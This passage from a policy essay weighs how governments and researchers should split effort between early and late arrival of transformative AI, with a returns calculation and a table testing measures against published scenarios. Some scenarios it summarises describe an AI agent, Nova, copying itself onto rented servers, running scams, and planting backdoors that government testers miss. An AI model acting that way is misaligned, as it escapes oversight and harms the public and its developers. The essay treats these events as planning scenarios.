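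This argument is weaker for harms that frighten people without damaging their institutions. Plan A starts with a series of alarming incidents, and so does one of the scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a set of stories written to help policymakers plan. In that scenario, an AI agent called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly through scams. Within weeks, AI safety is at the top of diplomatic agendas. A small disaster might therefore improve a government's preparations, but governments can't count on the first disaster being small.

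A longer wait also gives other catastrophes more time to happen. If, for illustration, the chance of a war or pandemic that set civilisation back were 1% a year, the total risk would be about 3% over three years and 18% over twenty. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates a smaller difference. Leaving aside AI takeover and extreme concentration of power, it puts the risk of such a catastrophe over the next century only two or three percentage points higher if AI fully automates its own research by 2045 instead of 2027.

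The two researchers also compare how good the future would be with arrival in 2027, 2035 or 2045 if people avoided an AI takeover. Both rate 2035 best, 30% to 50% better than 2027 and 55% to 90% better than 2045. An earlier arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power, while a later one gives authoritarian governments, especially China's, more time to catch up. These figures are uncertain, because one researcher's estimates are three to five times the other's, and they say they could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day. But their reasoning suggests that extra years are valuable only if governments use them well.

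### The competition for money, people and attention

People who expect an early arrival object that interim work takes resources away from the more dangerous case. The objection has merit, since relatively few people are working on an early arrival and the risk of takeover is probably higher in that case. Plans for it can also be specific because the world would still look much like today's. Work on an early arrival may also be more useful if the arrival is late than the reverse. A team that learns to detect deception in AI models in 2027 could still be useful in 2040, whereas wage insurance does not help prevent a takeover.

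The two kinds of work compete for some resources more than others. A hospital pays for its new network out of a health budget that would never have gone to alignment research. Engineers are harder to share, since someone who spends the week checking a benefits system can't spend it testing a frontier model. Political attention may be the scarcest resource. If a legislature will pass only one serious AI law in a session, a bill on jobs could displace a bill on dangerous training runs.

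The main reply to the objection is that returns diminish within each kind of work. The first few teams take the most promising projects, and later teams choose from what is left. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Part 4*, proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields in which people work on many separate problems, such as research, lobbying and industrial innovation. Each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, so going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. Cotton-Barratt supports the law with data from several fields, including drug approvals and the history of research.

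People also have different advantages. Forethought suggests that experienced researchers who can work on preventing takeover now should focus on early arrival. It suggests that donors should look closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend usefully in two years and donors' resources could grow in the meantime. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and at that pace it would be 2.6 to 9.3 times as large after ten years. People working on other problems, such as preventing coups or improving public reasoning, probably have the most influence if arrival is more than ten years away.

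### An illustrative split

A small calculation shows how these considerations fit together. It is an illustration, not a recommended budget.

Suppose there is a two-thirds chance of early arrival, meaning within twenty years, which is roughly what Ord's forecast implies. Suppose also that a unit of early work is worth twice as much as a unit of late work, provided that the arrival it prepares for is the one that happens. If *x* is the share of effort that goes to early arrival and returns are logarithmic, the expected value is

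(2/3 × 2) ln *x* + (1/3 × 1) ln(1 − *x*).

At the best split, moving one more hour of work from either side to the other would gain nothing:

(4/3) / *x* = (1/3) / (1 − *x*), so *x* = 4/5.

Four fifths of the effort goes to early arrival and one fifth to late arrival. The table shows how the split changes with the assumptions.

| Chance of early arrival | Value of early work relative to late work | Share for early arrival | Share for late arrival |
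|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 50% | 50% |
| 2/3 | 1 | 67% | 33% |
| **2/3** | **2** | **80%** | **20%** |
| 2/3 | 5 | 91% | 9% |
| 4/5 | 2 | 89% | 11% |
| 4/5 | 5 | 95% | 5% |

If the chance of a long interim is only one in five, preparing for a late arrival still gets 11% of the effort when preparing for an early one is worth twice as much, and 5% when it is worth five times as much.

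A slightly wrong split does little harm. Under the original assumptions, giving late arrival 33% instead of 20% is about as bad as losing 4% of the whole budget, while giving it 1% is as bad as losing 35%. So getting the exact shares right matters less than making sure neither scenario gets almost nothing.

The shares also describe everyone's combined effort. If 95% of all effort already went to early arrival, the next unit would do almost five times as much good on late arrival as on early. The balance may be close to that among people who work on AI risk, but it is probably the reverse in most governments. The same calculation could therefore rightly lead an alignment researcher to shift towards late arrival and a civil servant to shift towards early arrival.

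The result depends most on how much work for one case also helps with the other. If 10% of each unit of early work also helped with a late arrival, the best share for separate late work would fall from 20% to 11%. If 20% carried over, that share would fall to zero, because early work would already supply everything needed for a late arrival. This is the best argument for concentrating on early arrival. But an average can mislead because some kinds of work carry over much more than others. Alignment research may carry over almost completely while doing nothing to keep trained staff in a benefits office. Late work, such as better cyber defences, might also help with early arrival. If half of it did, the share for early work would fall from 80% to 60%.

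When no work carries over, logarithmic returns guarantee that both sides get something, because they make the first unit of work infinitely valuable. But real programmes can need a minimum size to be useful. A treaty with three inspectors, for example, would achieve nothing. In such cases, funding one programme properly could be better than funding two badly.

### Keeping rules useful through five presidential terms

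Work for a late arrival is wasted if the next government abolishes it. President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The government's AI testing centre, set up in the same period, survived with a new name and different priorities. A team with useful skills seems harder to abolish than an order, though Congress stopped funding its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, after more than two decades.

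Rules can also become obsolete while they are still in force. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, warns in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* that early choices in regulation are hard to undo. His example is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that would have set legal thresholds for training compute. He says the thresholds were out of date before the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. If algorithms keep getting about six times as efficient each year, a fixed threshold will soon miss models as capable as those it was written to cover.

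A more durable law would specify the danger, such as a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and let a technical agency choose the test for it. The agency would need to replace its tests regularly. In their joint statement in Asterisk, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* said that AI might match or beat experts on all the leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. A rule that applied above a certain score on one of those benchmarks would soon cover almost every model.

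Measured conditions also let people agree on a rule while they disagree about the future. Ball opposed SB 1047 because he thought models were not yet good enough at reflecting and correcting their own mistakes to pose catastrophic risks soon, but he promised to change his position if they became good enough. OpenAI then released o1, its first reasoning model, and within weeks Ball decided it met his condition. A year later he supported SB 53, the successor to SB 1047.

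Ball's example also shows the drawback of waiting, because California didn't have a law until a year after the condition was met. One reader pointed out to Ball that by the time a good policy is obvious, it may be impossible to pass. Ball himself expects AI politics to become coarser and more populist. Legislators could avoid both problems by passing a law now that takes effect only when an independent test shows that the condition holds. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* argues more generally that governments must develop tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives.

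**Scheduled review.** Legislators also need to decide what happens when a review ends in deadlock. In one of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, countries that have signed an AI treaty review its capability limit each year and can raise it only by a supermajority. If they can't agree, the limit stays the same. That is a good default for systems that might escape control, but over twenty years of slow progress it could let a minority of countries block ordinary products. Limits on the most dangerous training should therefore continue unless legislators vote to lift them, while restrictions on everyday uses should expire unless legislators vote to renew them.

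None of this works unless the government can measure AI for itself. Both camps in Asterisk want governments to build this technical expertise. A testing agency could also have a director whose term is longer than any presidency. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, serves for 15 years. Publishing the test results would also make it harder for a new administration to hide a change in the tests.

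If the interim is long, people who warned of an early arrival will have been publicly wrong for years, which could damage their credibility. Ord thinks most people hear a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining", and expects some complaints in 2027 because so many people took *AI 2027* as a firm prediction.

Years without transformative AI are evidence for a late arrival, but weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of arrival at 10% a year and another puts it at 2%. Ten years without transformative AI would have a 35% chance of happening if the first forecaster were right and an 82% chance if the second were. Someone who began by trusting them equally should then put about 30% on the first forecaster being right, down from 50%. That change is significant but doesn't justify disbanding the testing agency.

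Forecasters can protect their credibility by publishing probabilities instead of dates and by saying in advance, as Ball did, what would change their minds. Governments can help by justifying each measure with benefits that don't depend on when superintelligence arrives. Ord advises against tailoring plans to whoever currently runs the White House or the leading AI company, since neither is likely to be in the same position in 2035.

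### Testing measures against fast and gradual scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations describes two gradual scenarios and three fast ones, each with two endings. In the gradual ones, AI either reaches technical limits (*Plateau*) or becomes a useful product controlled by a few companies (*Big AI*). In the fast ones, AI speeds up its own development, and the result is international cooperation (*Diplomacy*), a contest between America and China (*Arms race*) or an intelligence explosion (*Take-off*).

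The Centre for Future Generations built the scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can automate AI research. These have 512 possible combinations of answers. The researchers discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or unhelpful to policymakers, and grouped the rest. They did not assign probabilities to the scenarios, and stopped updating them in April 2025.

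A measure that succeeds in a scenario may still fail in practice, because the writers decided what would happen. The gradual scenarios also end by 2029, so they cover only the first few years of a long interim. The scenarios are still useful for finding measures that depend on a particular kind of future. The verdicts in the table are based on events in the scenarios and a judgment about what each measure would have changed.

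| Measure | Gradual scenarios | Fast scenarios | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Safer supply chains help prevent an attack | Terrorists get a virus from a laboratory that doesn't screen | Useful in both |
| Cyber defence for small organisations | Ransomware overwhelms small firms and local governments | Services fail wherever defence is too expensive | Useful in both |
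| Technical staff in government | Officials overlook a breakthrough that soon spreads to hackers | Officials delay one dangerous release but approve a model with hidden plans | Useful in both |
| No AI control of weapons or other critical systems | Costs little, because most agents still need supervision | Automated retaliation speeds up a war | Useful in both |
| Retraining | Many workers have time to move into new careers | AI can do the new jobs within a year | Useful only if progress is gradual |
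| Ways to verify a deal on AI | Hardly needed, because governments lose interest in an arms race | A proposed pause fails because nobody can check it | Useful only if progress is fast |
| Permanent ban on powerful open-weight models | Leaves Europe dependent on a few American companies | Could keep a capable model from terrorists | Helps if fast, can harm if gradual |
| Licences for a few developers | Would protect companies that already dominate | Makes safety checks enforceable | Helps if fast, harms if gradual |

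Measures that help whether superintelligence arrives early or late need to be thorough. In *Take-off*, almost every DNA supplier screens its orders, but a terrorist group finds one that doesn't and releases an engineered virus at an airport. A quick lockdown contains it, though a few people die. Testing can also fail, as when government testers in *Diplomacy* approve Nova without discovering that it has planted backdoors in its developer's systems. Both camps in Asterisk already agree that current AI shouldn't control critical systems on its own, so that restriction may be the easiest measure to adopt.

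In *Diplomacy*, governments eventually give up on retraining and redistribute income instead. Payments that don't depend on why someone lost their job would help at either speed, though only a fast-growing economy could afford very large ones.

Verification research could still prove useful in the gradual scenarios, because a long interim might end in superintelligence and governments would then want the tools ready. The research costs very little, but the ideas take years to develop. Ord told Wiblin that people give up on verification too quickly. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their fleets of nuclear bombers, and someone eventually thought of sawing the aircraft in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Rivals could similarly destroy matching numbers of AI chips.

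The ban on open-weight models is the hardest to classify because the gradual scenarios give evidence both for and against it. In one ending, a research group removes the safeguards from an open model, and hackers use it to attack thousands of systems. Governments then ban such releases, too late to recall the model. In another ending, an American ban comes first and leaves Europeans with no good alternative when the main AI companies threaten to withdraw. The scenarios include no future in which powerful open models are available without large-scale misuse, so they may make a ban look better than it is. A temporary delay for models that fail a specific safety test would avoid much of the harm in both endings.

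Licences have a similar problem. In the best ending of *Diplomacy*, licensed companies accept inspections and pay a 25% tax on AI, and the global economy grows by 7% a year. But because only a few companies get licences, the same law in a world like *Big AI* would shield the dominant companies from competition without preventing any intelligence explosion. Plan A's large stocks of chips can also help in one future and do harm in another, because of Davidson's "dry tinder" objection.

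American export controls on AI chips could help America if AI arrives early and hurt it if AI arrives late, however fast progress is at the end. In *Big AI*, the controls keep Chinese companies more than a year behind, while in *Arms race* they add to the tensions that lead to a crisis over Taiwan. Ord worries that by 2035 China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry and might be ahead, but neither scenario lasts long enough to test this. A government that uses export controls should review them every few years against a measured condition, such as how far Chinese chips lag behind American ones.

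A programme that serves both an early and a late arrival doesn't require a compromise between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a middle ground is hard to find, and half-measures wouldn't help if superintelligence arrived early. Governments can immediately fund the measures that are useful in both kinds of future. They can also write the licensing law now, with its tests and inspection rules, and leave it inactive until a model meets the conditions. If that takes fifteen years, the main cost will be a small staff and a yearly exercise to check that the law still works.
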